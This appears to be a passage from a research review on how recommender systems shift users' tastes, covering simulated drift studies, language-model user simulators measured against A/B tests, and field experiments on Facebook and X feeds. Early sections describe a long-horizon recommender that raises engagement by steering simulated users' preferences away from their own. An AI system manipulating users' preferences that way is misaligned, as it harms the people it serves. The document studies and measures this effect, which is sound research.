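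The baseline for the forecast is the drift under random recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues call natural preference shifts. It is a proxy for how a person's tastes would develop if they could see the whole catalogue and choose freely, because nobody can supply that data. Random lists remove the recommender's targeting but can still influence people. Under the mere-exposure rule, a random feed would pull everyone towards the average of the catalogue, while a person with no recommender might keep searching for old favourites.

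All the users in their experiments were simulated. The researchers represented each taste as a direction on a circle and started users near 130 degrees. They made users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees choose more predictably, so a recommender could do better by shifting users' tastes toward those directions. The training data were 7,500 histories of ten choices each, collected under a mixture of recommenders.

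The researchers then compared a myopic recommender, a long-horizon one, and another long-horizon one penalized for moving users away from their initial preferences and from their natural preference shifts. They scored each recommender by adding up the value of the items users chose under the users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations.

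| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural shifts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Myopic | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Penalised long-horizon | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one. The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but the items its users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes.

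These percentages depend heavily on the scoring. The penalised recommender was trained on the same three values that make up the total, with equal weights, so its high score mainly shows that the training worked. Its engagement was 30% lower than under the ordinary long-horizon recommender, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but that a platform might well object to.

The scores in the table also come from the simulated users' true preferences, which no real platform has. When the researchers used the learned network instead, for both training and scoring, the penalised recommender still beat the unpenalised one, but the network underestimated the gap. It estimated a total of 15.2 for the penalised recommender, close to the true 15.5, but 7.2 for the unpenalised one, more than twice its true score of 3.4. One likely reason is that the unpenalised recommender, which shifted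 preferences most, pushed users into situations that were rare in the training data.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can lead to the same choices. This caused little trouble in their tests, where the network represented preferences in a way that suited the simulated tastes, which were arranged in a circle. The estimates also stayed fairly accurate when they gave the network a somewhat wrong choice model.

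### Simulations that start from real data

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, combine real ratings with an assumed drift rule. Their recommender gives each item a score s and predicts that the user will like it with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The simulated user's true probability of liking it is

σ(s) + γ × a × r(s)

where r(s) = 2.33 × s × exp(−s²), and γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity to influence. The factor a keeps the result between 0 and 1. It equals 1 − σ(s) when the score is zero or above and σ(s) when it is below zero.

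With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the recommender predicts a 62% chance that the user will like the item, but the true chance is 79%. The recommender raises its score to reduce this error. At a score of 1 it predicts 73%, but by then the true chance is 85%. For disliked items, the true chance is lower than predicted, so the recommender lowers its score. The paper proves that, as long as the items are varied enough, the recommender's estimate of the user's preferences becomes more extreme at every step.

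The formula also makes the user's taste depend entirely on the recommender's current estimate. If an engineer reset every score to zero, a real user would keep her interests, but the simulated user would instantly become indifferent to everything, however many football videos she had enjoyed.

Kalimeris and colleagues used ratings from the 50 most active raters in each of two datasets, MovieLens and a Yahoo music dataset. They fitted these users' starting vectors and the item vectors to the ratings. They chose the drift formula themselves and tried sensitivities from 0.2 to 0.8, without fitting either to changes in anyone's tastes. Simulated preferences also became extreme from these real starting points, as expected from the proof.

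The same paper reports an experiment on Facebook with people whose video recommendations had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity over a week. For about 37,000 of them, Facebook multiplied the ranking score of such videos by 0.1, while a control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This is good evidence that showing less of it didn't reduce engagement, but the experiment did not test whether either group's tastes had changed. Engagement could have risen because the recommender had overestimated these people's interest in the videos all along.

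Piao, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for "information cocoons", in which people receive an increasingly narrow range of content. They used more than 500 million records from a video platform and Microsoft News, according to Tsinghua University's *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?* They measured the range of content with entropy, which is high when someone's content is spread evenly over many topics. An even split over four topics gives an entropy of 2 bits, while 70% on one topic and 10% on each of the others gives about 1.4. Over a year, entropy fell by varying amounts for more than 57% of active users, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system*.

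That percentage is less striking than it seems, because entropy would have fallen for about half of users even if it had only varied at random. The excess is unlikely to be chance in such a large dataset, but the recommender may not be the cause. People may try many topics when they join a platform and then settle on a few. A narrower mix of content also doesn't necessarily mean that a user's tastes have narrowed.

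The team then built a model in which two forces create cocoons: the algorithm matches people with content similar to what they have already seen, and positive feedback amplifies the effect. Negative feedback and random exploration counteract these forces. Depending on the balance between them, the model's users end up with diverse content, in a partial cocoon or in a deep one. The simulations took their starting conditions from the two datasets, but the model generated the feedback between people and the algorithm. As in Kalimeris's simulations, people's starting points are therefore more realistic than the way they change.

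### Testing a fitted simulation against later tastes

Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, checked how long a simulation fitted to real behavior stays accurate. They were mainly interested in children, whose tastes change quickly and whom researchers can't easily experiment on. Their data covered five years of music listening, starting in October 2011, by 1,262 people who were then 12 to 25 years old.

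The researchers trained recommenders on the first six months and used the next six to fit a choice model to each person. The model, which comes from research on memory, gives each genre an activation equal to the sum of t^(−d) over the person's past encounters with it, where t is the number of hours since each encounter. With a low d, people favour genres they have played often, and with a high d, genres they have played recently. The researchers tried six values of d for each person and kept the one that best matched that person's listening. They then simulated the fitting period and the four years after it, about 235 weekly rounds, and compared the genres of newly discovered artists in the simulation with those in real life.

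For listeners who were 13 at the start, the match between the simulation and the real data was 0.68 in the first four weeks, where 1 is a perfect match. It fell to 0.58 a year later and to 0.50 by the time they were 17. Alternative music's share of the artists they actually discovered fell from about 17% to 13% over the whole period, while its share in the simulation rose slightly, from about 21% to 22%.

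The match declined for listeners of every age, not only children, and much of the decline came in the first year and a half. Fitting a separate value of d for each person hardly helped either. With the recommender that best matched real listening, it raised the average match during the fitting period from 0.624, using the best single value for everyone, to 0.625.

The total amount of change in the simulation looked much more realistic. Averaged over the whole period, the similarity between people's real discoveries and their original tastes was 0.632, compared with 0.646 in the simulations with one recommender and 0.617 with the other. A researcher who checked only how far simulated listeners had moved from their starting point might not have noticed that they had moved in different directions from the real ones.

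This tests forecasts of behavior rather than induced drift. The simulated listeners had no explicit drift rule and could discover artists only through the recommender, while real listeners were also influenced by friends, radio and changing fashions. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from influences the simulation left out. But anyone forecasting how a recommender will change someone's taste over several years has to account for those influences too, or at least show that they would be the same under any recommender.

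### Why past clicks can't validate a new recommender

Even a simulation that predicted later behavior well under the old recommender could fail under a new one. For example, a site might show football only to people who already love it. In one model of its users, exposure increases liking up to a ceiling, which these fans have already reached. In another, tastes never change. Both models predict the fans' clicks equally well, but their predictions differ if a new recommender shows football to other people. Testing the models on a held-out part of the log wouldn't show which is right, because those clicks also come from fans.

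Suppose a new recommender starts showing football to people who love cooking. The first model predicts that many of them will become football fans, and the second predicts that none will. The log contains no cooking fans who were shown mostly football, so we can't use it to tell which prediction is right.

Carroll and colleagues recognize this problem and hope that real logs will come from many different recommenders. That would help if the recommenders had made different enough choices. Ten versions of a system that all avoid showing football to cooking fans would leave the same gap as one. Researchers can also check a simulator's forecasts against A/B tests, though most of those tests measure behavior over a short period.

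### Random exposure and access to data

Random recommendations help fill the gap because they show people items the usual system would not have chosen for them. *KuaiRand* (2022) is a dataset from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. Over two weeks, the researchers inserted randomly chosen videos into people's normal feeds millions of times, without the users' knowledge. They recorded 12 kinds of response, including clicks, favourites and viewing time.

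The recommender's estimate of a user's interests did not affect which of these random videos the user saw. If people responded differently to random football videos at the end of the two weeks than at the beginning, this would suggest that their interests had changed, independently of any improvement in targeting. The data could also help identify the cause. By chance, some people will have received more random football videos than others in the first week. If they responded more warmly to random football videos in the second week than the others did, the earlier exposure would be a likely explanation.

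Such an analysis would measure the effect of a few extra videos over a few days, while the ordinary recommender filled the rest of the feed. It could help researchers choose a drift rule, or show that the rule's constant was far too large. It couldn't show how a year with a different recommender would change users' preferences.

The ordinary recommender may also react to what people do with the random videos. If someone clicks on a random football video, she may get more football in the rest of her feed, and those later videos might be what changes her taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports signs of such a reaction in a field experiment. After a campaign on a platform, the share of celebrity content in recommendations rose by 1.1% and 1.7%, in relative terms, for two groups of users with moderate earlier exposure to it, but hardly changed for a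 group at one end of the exposure range. Recommendations shifted across 38 content categories, which the paper describes as hard to explain by users' habits alone. Random assignment can show that an intervention changed later viewing, but separating the user's effect from the recommender's requires a record of what the recommender showed next.

Few public datasets are that complete. MovieLens has ratings and the Amazon data Bae used in 2026 have reviews, but neither records all the items people saw and passed over. In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. A useful request for measuring induced drift would cover the same users over many months, with every list they saw, the probability that the system would show each item, and the dates when the ranking model changed. It would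 also include any items the platform had placed at random, since those give the cleanest repeated measure of what people like.

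## Do simulated users predict the results of real A/B tests?

Researchers can check a simulator more strictly against A/B tests than against logs, because logs only record how people responded to the recommender that was running at the time. They take two ranking policies that a platform has already compared on real users, run both on simulated users, and see whether the difference between the policies is the same.

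Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *USERARENA*, measure how well a simulated A/B test matches the real one with an effect ratio, the simulated effect divided by the real effect. Suppose real users click on 4.0% of the items they see under the old ranking and 4.5% under the new one, while simulated users click on 6.0% and 6.1%. The real effect is 0.5 percentage points and the simulated effect is 0.1, so the ratio is 0.2. A ratio of 1 is a perfect match, zero means the simulated users didn't respond to the change, and a negative ratio means the simulation ranked the two policies in the wrong order. The ratio depends only on the differences between policies, so a simulator whose users click far too often can still score 1.

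### One pair of policies, eight simulators

UserArena is a benchmark built from 64,729 shopping sessions by 11,010 users of a large Asian e-commerce platform. Its simulated shoppers are language models. At each step, the model receives the current page, the session so far and usually a profile of the shopper, then outputs an action such as scrolling, clicking, adding an item to the cart or leaving.

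Zhao and colleagues took one pair of ranking policies from a production A/B test and tried each policy on 5,000 simulated users. They measured the number of clicks divided by the number of times the system showed an item. They tested eight simulators. Five were trained on shopping behavior, including the one from *AlignUSER* (2026) and the researchers' own, OPTD. The other three were general-purpose models: the small Qwen3.5-2B, on which the researchers had built all five trained simulators, and two much more capable GPT-6 models from OpenAI.

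| Simulator | Effect ratio |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, without further training | 0.004 |
| AlignUSER | 0.020 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.162 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.191 |
| STA | 0.297 |
| OPTD | 0.713 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2.154 |

All eight simulators favored the right policy, but they were tested on only one pair, so a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right. They were much less accurate about the size of the effect. Four of the five trained simulators predicted less than a third of the real effect, while GPT-6-Luna predicted more than twice the real effect. Because some predictions were too low and others too high, no standard correction would fix them all. For example, doubling every prediction would make Customer-R1 more accurate but both GPT-6 models less accurate.

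The low ratios may be due to training on recorded actions, which mostly teaches a model what shoppers typically do. A simulator that clicked on one item in twenty, whatever the page showed, could match the average click rate and still have an effect ratio of zero. Customer-R1 came fairly close to this. In single sessions, its rate of clicks per action on the feed was within 2.3 percentage points of real shoppers' rate, but it reproduced only 19% of the policy effect. STA's click rate was off by 10.8 points, yet it reproduced 30% of the effect. The GPT-6 models may have the opposite fault and weigh each product against the shopper's profile more carefully than a person scrolling through a feed would, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

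OPTD's training partly addresses this problem. A second, fixed copy of the model receives a summary of what the shopper seemed to want over the whole session, and OPTD learns to match that copy's predictions without seeing the summary. This may lead it to learn why shoppers click as well as how often.

Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for the ratios, and these could be wide. Suppose the two policies have click rates of 5.0% and 5.2%, and each simulated user sees 50 items. Even if every click were independent, chance alone could move the simulated difference by about 0.12 points either way, or 0.6 on the effect ratio, so OPTD's lead over STA could be due to chance. A simulation could reduce this noise by testing both policies on the same simulated users, which no real A/B test can do, but Zhao and colleagues split their users between the policies, as is usual.

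### Getting the order right

The evidence looks better when simulators are used only to rank recommenders. In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) checked their simulator against 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform, using the average number of pages visited as the outcome. SimUSER gives a language model a memory of a real user's history and a persona with an age, an occupation and personality traits. The model proposes five personas and keeps the one that rates the user's own past items highest relative to other people's items.

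Bougie and Watanabe measured the match with a Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order. SimUSER had a higher correlation than two earlier language-model simulators, RecAgent and Agent4Rec. The AlignUSER paper also uses 55 past tests on a food platform. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), which gives its simulated users a daily life as context, also reports a rank correlation over 55 real tests. Much of this evidence may therefore come from a single platform.

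A simulator can have a high rank correlation and a very poor effect ratio. If three new rankings actually raise page visits by 1%, 2% and 3%, a simulator that predicts 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.03% has a perfect Spearman correlation but an effect ratio of 0.01 for each ranking. AlignUSER could therefore rank policies well on the food platform and still have an effect ratio of 0.020 in UserArena. Zhao and colleagues had also retrained it on a small model for a different kind of shop, which may have contributed to the low score.

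An engineer choosing between versions of a recommender may only need a simulation to rank them correctly. Bougie and Watanabe also used SimUSER to choose a recommender's settings. They report that average page visits rose from 3.21 to 3.87 with those settings, compared with 3.26 for settings chosen by a standard accuracy score. But someone who wants to know how far a recommender will move people's tastes needs the simulation to predict the size of users' response.

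Some work presented as simulated A/B testing involves no live test. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces A/B Agent, a simulated user that browses an imitation film site with posters and has simulated fatigue. The paper compares the agent's behavior with results in a column headed "Real-World", but that column measures how well each recommender predicted choices in a held-out part of an old dataset, whose users never saw the new recommendations.

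Their results do show how much the size of an effect can depend on the language model. A/B Agent mostly ranked the five recommenders in the same order as the held-out data with each of three models. With fashion products, however, the gap in click rate between the best recommender and random recommendations was 3.8 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini, 6.1 with GPT-4o and 9.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so at most one of these estimates can be right for real users.

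### Matching tastes and fooling judges

Most checks on simulated users don't compare recommendation policies. One common check is whether the simulated user recognizes the real user's tastes. Bougie and Watanabe gave each simulated user 20 films and asked which ones its human counterpart had interacted with. When the person had interacted with half of the films, their simulator, SimUSER, was right 79% of the time. When the share was only a tenth, its accuracy fell to 68%, while answering "no" to everything would have scored 90%. The test is slightly unfair to the simulator, because people would like many films they have never come across, and choosing one of those counts as an error.

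Simulators can do well on tests of how well they match users' tastes simply by clicking more. *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (Tang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) found that Agent4Rec matched more of real shoppers' product choices than the paper's own simulator, RecVerse. But Agent4Rec's add-to-cart rate was 55%, compared with 16% for real shoppers and 20% for RecVerse. RecVerse's session length and click rate were also fairly realistic, though its conversion rate was about a third of the real one.

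Tang and colleagues also asked judges which of two shopping sessions seemed more realistic. The judges preferred the real session to RecVerse's in 74% of comparisons, and to STA's in 98%. In a similar test in UserArena, judges had to say which of two sessions came from a machine. They correctly picked OPTD's 39% of the time, wrongly picked the real shopper's 26% of the time, and were otherwise unsure. People therefore found OPTD's sessions hard to tell from real ones, but OPTD still missed 29% of the effect of a change in ranking. The A/B comparison didn't include RecVerse.

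A convincing simulated session is weak evidence that a simulator can predict the effect of changing the recommendation policy, because judges don't see how the same shopper would have responded to different recommendations. Bougie and Watanabe used a language model, GPT-4o, as the judge, and it gave SimUSER 4.4 out of 5 for human-likeness on films. This score is even weaker evidence, since a language model may make the same mistakes as the simulator about how people behave.

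Many simulators have a setting for how active a user is, which should affect only how long they browse. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) switched simulated users from low to high activity without changing their tastes or recommendations. The users browsed for longer, as intended, but they also began accepting items that suited them less, a fault that can go unnoticed when a persona seems believable. With Agent4Rec on film data, average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 7.4 out of 10.

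Real people show no sign of this. In the MovieLens data, more active users gave lower ratings on average, with a rank correlation of −0.37. The correlation was also negative among users of a CD shop, but only −0.07.

The fault can also distort comparisons between recommenders. Kim and colleagues cut the share of well-matched films in the lists from half to a tenth. Satisfaction fell by 0.12 points for Agent4Rec users with low activity, and by 0.93 for the same users switched to high activity. The activity setting, which was supposed to have nothing to do with taste, therefore made the measured effect of the same change almost eight times larger. SimUSER's users were also far too easily pleased when active, but their satisfaction fell by about 1 point at both settings.

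Kim and colleagues propose telling the simulator whether each page is above or below the user's usual standard, judged from their history, and making the simulated user leave after two poor pages in a row. They report that this reduces the distortion, but it addresses only one trait, and a typical persona has several.

### A narrower job at YouTube Music

Google has had more success with a much smaller task. New users of YouTube Music scroll through a list of artists, select the ones they like, and press "Done" when they want to stop. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) wanted to compare methods of choosing which artists to show without testing bad methods on real new users, who go through the process only once.

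Hsu and colleagues' simulator has two parts. The first generates a new user's tastes. They trained it on data from people who had already completed the process, and treated the artists those people played most in their first weeks as their true tastes. The second predicts whether a user with given tastes will select or skip each artist, and whether the user will continue. Hsu and colleagues trained the models on data from several selection methods so that the simulated users would respond sensibly to a new one, and connected the models to the software that runs the real service.

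Mladenov, Pine and colleagues report that the simulations reliably predicted key measures when new methods went live. In the conference abstract of the same paper (2024), they add that simulation was sometimes more reliable than a live experiment because it could run on a larger scale. This is possible when the real difference is small and the live test has too few users to detect it. But a larger simulation reduces only the error due to chance, so it can't correct for a wrong model of users.

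This task avoids most of the difficulties of simulating preference drift because it lasts one session, offers users very few choices, and doesn't require their tastes to change. The modellers can also compare users' selections with their later listening records. However, Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that what people play in their first weeks partly reflects recommendations based on the artists they selected, though they expect searches and exploration to dilute this effect over time. If those recommendations change people's tastes, the simulator's "true" tastes already include some induced drift. That probably matters little for choosing which artists to show a newcomer, but it would matter a great deal for predicting tastes a year later.

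### A closed loop with language-model users

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* uses users simulated by language models for that harder kind of question. It compares how much conventional and generative recommenders narrow what people see over repeated rounds. A conventional recommender gives each item a score. A generative recommender represents each item as a short series of codes, from coarse to fine, and produces a recommendation one code at a time, much as a language model produces words.

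It simulated about 4,900 buyers of office products and 19,400 buyers of toys and games, starting from real Amazon histories. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender offered every user five products, a language model chose one for the user, and the recommender retrained on the results. Every five cycles, the language model also rewrote each user's profile based on their choices. These rewrites determine how preferences drift, so the drift rule is harder to inspect than an explicit formula.

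The range of product categories on users' lists shrank in most cases, usually more slowly with generative recommenders. With office products, users' lists also became more alike under the conventional recommenders. By the last cycle, the average overlap between two users' lists (Jaccard index) was 0.22 and 0.14 for the two conventional systems and 0.11 and 0.06 for the two generative ones. But with toys, one generative system finished with more overlap than either conventional one. One generative system also narrowed in a less visible way, as the ten most common opening codes grew from 27% of its office recommendations to 87%.

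The study reports no comparison with an A/B test and no evaluation by human judges. It acknowledges that its simulated users were not calibrated against real interactions, that each configuration ran only once, and that the amount of narrowing is not an estimate of what would happen in reality. It also measures narrowing in users' exposure rather than in their tastes.

Requiring simulated users to pick one of the five products in every cycle probably matters more than the lack of calibration. The real customers in Hazrati and Ricci's data usually picked nothing. A simulated user who dislikes all five products still has to choose one, and the recommender trains on that choice.

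The study presents its results as a controlled comparison, in which every recommender faces the same simulated users. This is a reasonable defence if errors in the simulated users affect all the recommenders about equally. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, give a reason to doubt that they do. They ran recommenders in two simulated worlds. The only difference was that in one, users grew to like topics they were shown and got bored if they saw the same topic too often.

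Turning these changes on made one neural-network recommender, CF-NADE, perform significantly worse, but it helped a simple recommender that showed everyone the items with the highest average ratings. The simple recommender did no better than random choice when tastes were fixed, but its ratings climbed when tastes could change, because it pushed users towards a few topics. Average liking for two of those topics rose from about 3 to more than 4.5 on a five-point scale. So a mistake in the drift rule can change which recommender looks better, even when all of them are tested on the same users.

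### Predicting clicks now and tastes later

Even an effect ratio of exactly 1 would be little evidence that a simulator models drift correctly. Suppose two simulators correctly predict that a new ranking will initially raise the click rate by 0.50 percentage points. In one, tastes are fixed and the increase stays at 0.50 points, while in the other, people come to like what the new ranking shows them and the increase grows by 0.01 points a week. After one week the predictions differ by 2%, far less than the 29% by which UserArena's best simulator missed. After 50 weeks, the first simulator still predicts an increase of 0.50 points, while the second predicts 1.00.

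A short test would not rule out either of them, but a test that ran for the full 50 weeks could rule out at least one. Matching clicks would still not prove that tastes had changed, for the same reason that clicks in a log don't.

UserArena links about ten visits per shopper on average and checks whether simulated behavior stays realistic across them. This is a useful test of consistency, but it compares simulated and recorded shoppers without changing the recommender, so it can't show whether a different recommender would have given those shoppers different tastes.

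Krauth and colleagues argue that failure in a simulation is more informative than success. They write that good performance gives no "carte blanche" to expect the same in the real world, but failure is "strong negative evidence", much as engineers would distrust a learning algorithm that couldn't solve a toy problem. They are clearly right about success, and their own popularity-based recommender is an example, since it succeeded by changing its simulated users.

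The second half depends on why the recommender failed. A recommender that can't learn fixed, simple tastes from plenty of data probably has something wrong with it. CF-NADE's poor results with changing tastes are weaker evidence of a flaw, because real tastes may not change the way the simulated ones did. A simulation that finds no difference between two recommenders can be just as misleading. Someone who relied on AlignUSER in UserArena would have concluded that the two ranking policies were practically the same, when the real effect was 50 times as large as the simulated one.

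Krauth's asymmetry works better when the simulator is what is being tested. If a new ranking brings 100 extra clicks on football videos in an A/B test and the simulator produces only 20, a drift rule that responds to clicks receives a fifth of the extra clicks it should. Even if the simulator produces all 100, the modeller still has to specify how much each click changes the user's preferences, because the A/B test doesn't measure that.

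## What happens to real users when their feed ranking is changed?

An A/B test can show that a new ranking brings more clicks, but it rarely shows whether it has changed the people clicking. Several large field experiments have looked for such changes by altering people's feeds for days or months and surveying them before and after, mostly about politics. All of them measured affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own political party and towards the other.

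### Three experiments on Facebook in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Under the agreement, the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan, and Meta could not block publication. Three of the experiments changed the feeds of consenting users from 24 September to 23 December.

Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a reverse-chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. People spent about 21% less time on Facebook and 11% less on Instagram. On Facebook, the share of political content rose by about two percentage points, from roughly 14%. Affective polarization did not change significantly on either platform.

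Another experiment removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds. According to *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), these people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news. They also knew less about current events, by about 0.07 standard deviations, but their political opinions did not measurably change. The fall in knowledge shows that the surveys could detect a fairly small change.

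The third experiment is the closest to the filter bubbles in the simulations. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 people. The researchers used a Facebook classifier to predict each person's political leaning, then ranked all posts from friends, Pages and groups with the same leaning lower, including nonpolitical posts.

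On a typical day, people in the control group saw 267 items, 143 of them from like-minded sources. People in the treatment group saw 255, with 92 from like-minded sources. The like-minded share fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from opposing sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, which made up less than half of the difference, and sources with no clear leaning made up the rest. Time on Facebook did not change significantly.

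The researchers surveyed people's attitudes after the election, between six and thirteen weeks into the treatment. None of their eight main measures changed significantly. These included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. They also looked for effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge, and none of the 272 estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests.

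A later paper from the same project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), reports a similar result. Removing political ads for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on political knowledge or polarization among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

### What a null result excludes

An experiment that detects no effect can rule out only effects large enough for it to detect. Researchers usually express the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people differ. If men's heights have an SD of 7 cm, a diet that made men 2 mm taller would have an effect of about 0.03 SD.

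Suppose an experiment has n people in each of two groups and surveys them once. Even if the treatment does nothing, the group averages will differ a little by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that difference, is √(2/n) SD. By the usual convention, a result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that. Setting the effect d equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) and rearranging gives

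n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

Detecting an effect of 0.12 SD therefore requires about 1,090 people per group, and detecting one a quarter of that size, 0.03 SD, requires about 17,400, or sixteen times as many.

By this formula, Nyhan's experiment, with about 11,700 people per group, could reliably detect an effect as small as 0.037 SD. Nyhan and colleagues report a smaller limit for affective polarization, 0.019 SD, because they also surveyed people before the treatment. Someone who detests the other party in November probably detested it in September, so adjusting for the September answer removes most of that difference between people. If the two answers have a correlation of ρ, the required sample shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.85, an experiment needs about 4,800 people per group to detect 0.03 SD instead of 17,400. Averaging several later surveys also helps because it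 reduces the effect of people's passing moods.

Nyhan and colleagues write that they can confidently rule out effects of ±0.12 SD or more on all eight main measures. That limit is cautious for every measure except the least precise one, which combined vote choice with opinions of the candidates and could have moved by as much as 0.11 SD. For affective polarization, the 95% confidence intervals in all three feed experiments extended only about 0.03 SD either side of the estimate.

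These limits make it possible to test a simulation that specifies how fast preferences drift. If the ordinary feed in a simulation raises hostility by 0.01 SD a week and a changed feed stops the rise, the two groups should differ by 0.06 to 0.13 SD after six to thirteen weeks. The Facebook experiments would almost certainly have detected that difference. If the rise is only 0.001 SD a week, the difference would be about 0.01 SD, and the experiments would probably have missed it. Yet over twenty years, the slower drift would add up to about 1 SD if nothing counteracted it.

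The size of the change to the feed also matters. Nyhan's treatment removed about a third of people's exposure to like-minded sources. If the effect is proportional to exposure, removing all of it would have about three times the effect, so an upper limit of 0.03 SD for the treatment implies a limit of about 0.09 SD for complete removal. The effect may not be proportional, though. Nyhan and colleagues warn that adding like-minded content might polarize people more than removing it depolarizes them, and that three months can't capture the effects of years on Facebook.

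Experiments that randomly assign individuals also miss effects that reach everyone at once. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* criticizes the chronological-feed experiment for this, because a ranking algorithm can change what people post by rewarding some kinds of post over others. Both groups then see those posts, which is the same kind of spillover that affects A/B tests.

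### The dispute over the control group

The chronological-feed experiment used Facebook's usual ranking as its comparison, but Meta was altering that ranking around the November 2020 election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes in that period, partly to limit the spread of claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

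Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower under Facebook's ranking than in the chronological feed. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election, during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argue that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the 40.9% difference. The result therefore may not show that the ranking normally protects people from misinformation.

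If the changes lowered the share by 24% throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed, then without them the usual ranking would have shown roughly 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. The real correction could be smaller, since the election came almost six weeks into the experiment, or larger, since a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the changes' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, so their percentages aren't exactly comparable.

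The timing is hard to settle because the full list of changes and their dates went to a congressional committee but is not public. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of the changes, based on a leaked committee memo that Jackson helped write. One change demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud, and Meta withdrew it on 30 November, more than three weeks before the experiment ended. Others demoted low-quality news publishers or people who repeatedly posted false content.

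Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stand by their process and results, and say they had cautioned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. According to a news story excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the journal *Science* did not consider a correction warranted, and Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions at the time.

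The criticism mainly weakens the claim about misinformation. The finding that attitudes stayed the same still holds for the two feeds people saw, but neither was Facebook's usual ranking in a quieter month, so the experiment can't show how that ranking affects attitudes. The like-minded and reshare experiments are less exposed to this problem because the same changing system ranked both groups' feeds. However, the emergency changes may have removed some of the most inflammatory posts from both groups' feeds, leaving less for the treatments to change.

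### Changing what the posts say

The Meta experiments selected posts by date, by who had posted them or by whether someone had shared them. Language models now let researchers select posts by content, and a browser extension lets them do so without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used both on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published a version of the study in 2025.

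Their extension intercepted each person's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight traits, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four traits counted as polarizing. The server then reordered the posts and returned the feed, which took about three seconds when someone first opened it.

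The study ran for ten days, with no intervention for the first three so that the researchers could record people's usual behavior. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 took part in an experiment that pushed polarizing posts down the feed and 529 in one that added more of them. Each experiment had its own control group. The day after the study ended, people rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

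People whose feeds showed fewer polarizing posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did, and people whose feeds showed more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. Reposts, likes and time on X did not change significantly.

Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for removing polarizing posts and from 0.17 to 4.79 degrees for the second experiment. If the true effect of removing the posts were 2.11 degrees, an experiment this noisy would produce a significant result only about 56% of the time. Significant results from such experiments tend to exaggerate the effect, because smaller estimates don't reach significance. Still, two separate experiments shifted feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, and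 short surveys within the feed gave similar results, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single result.

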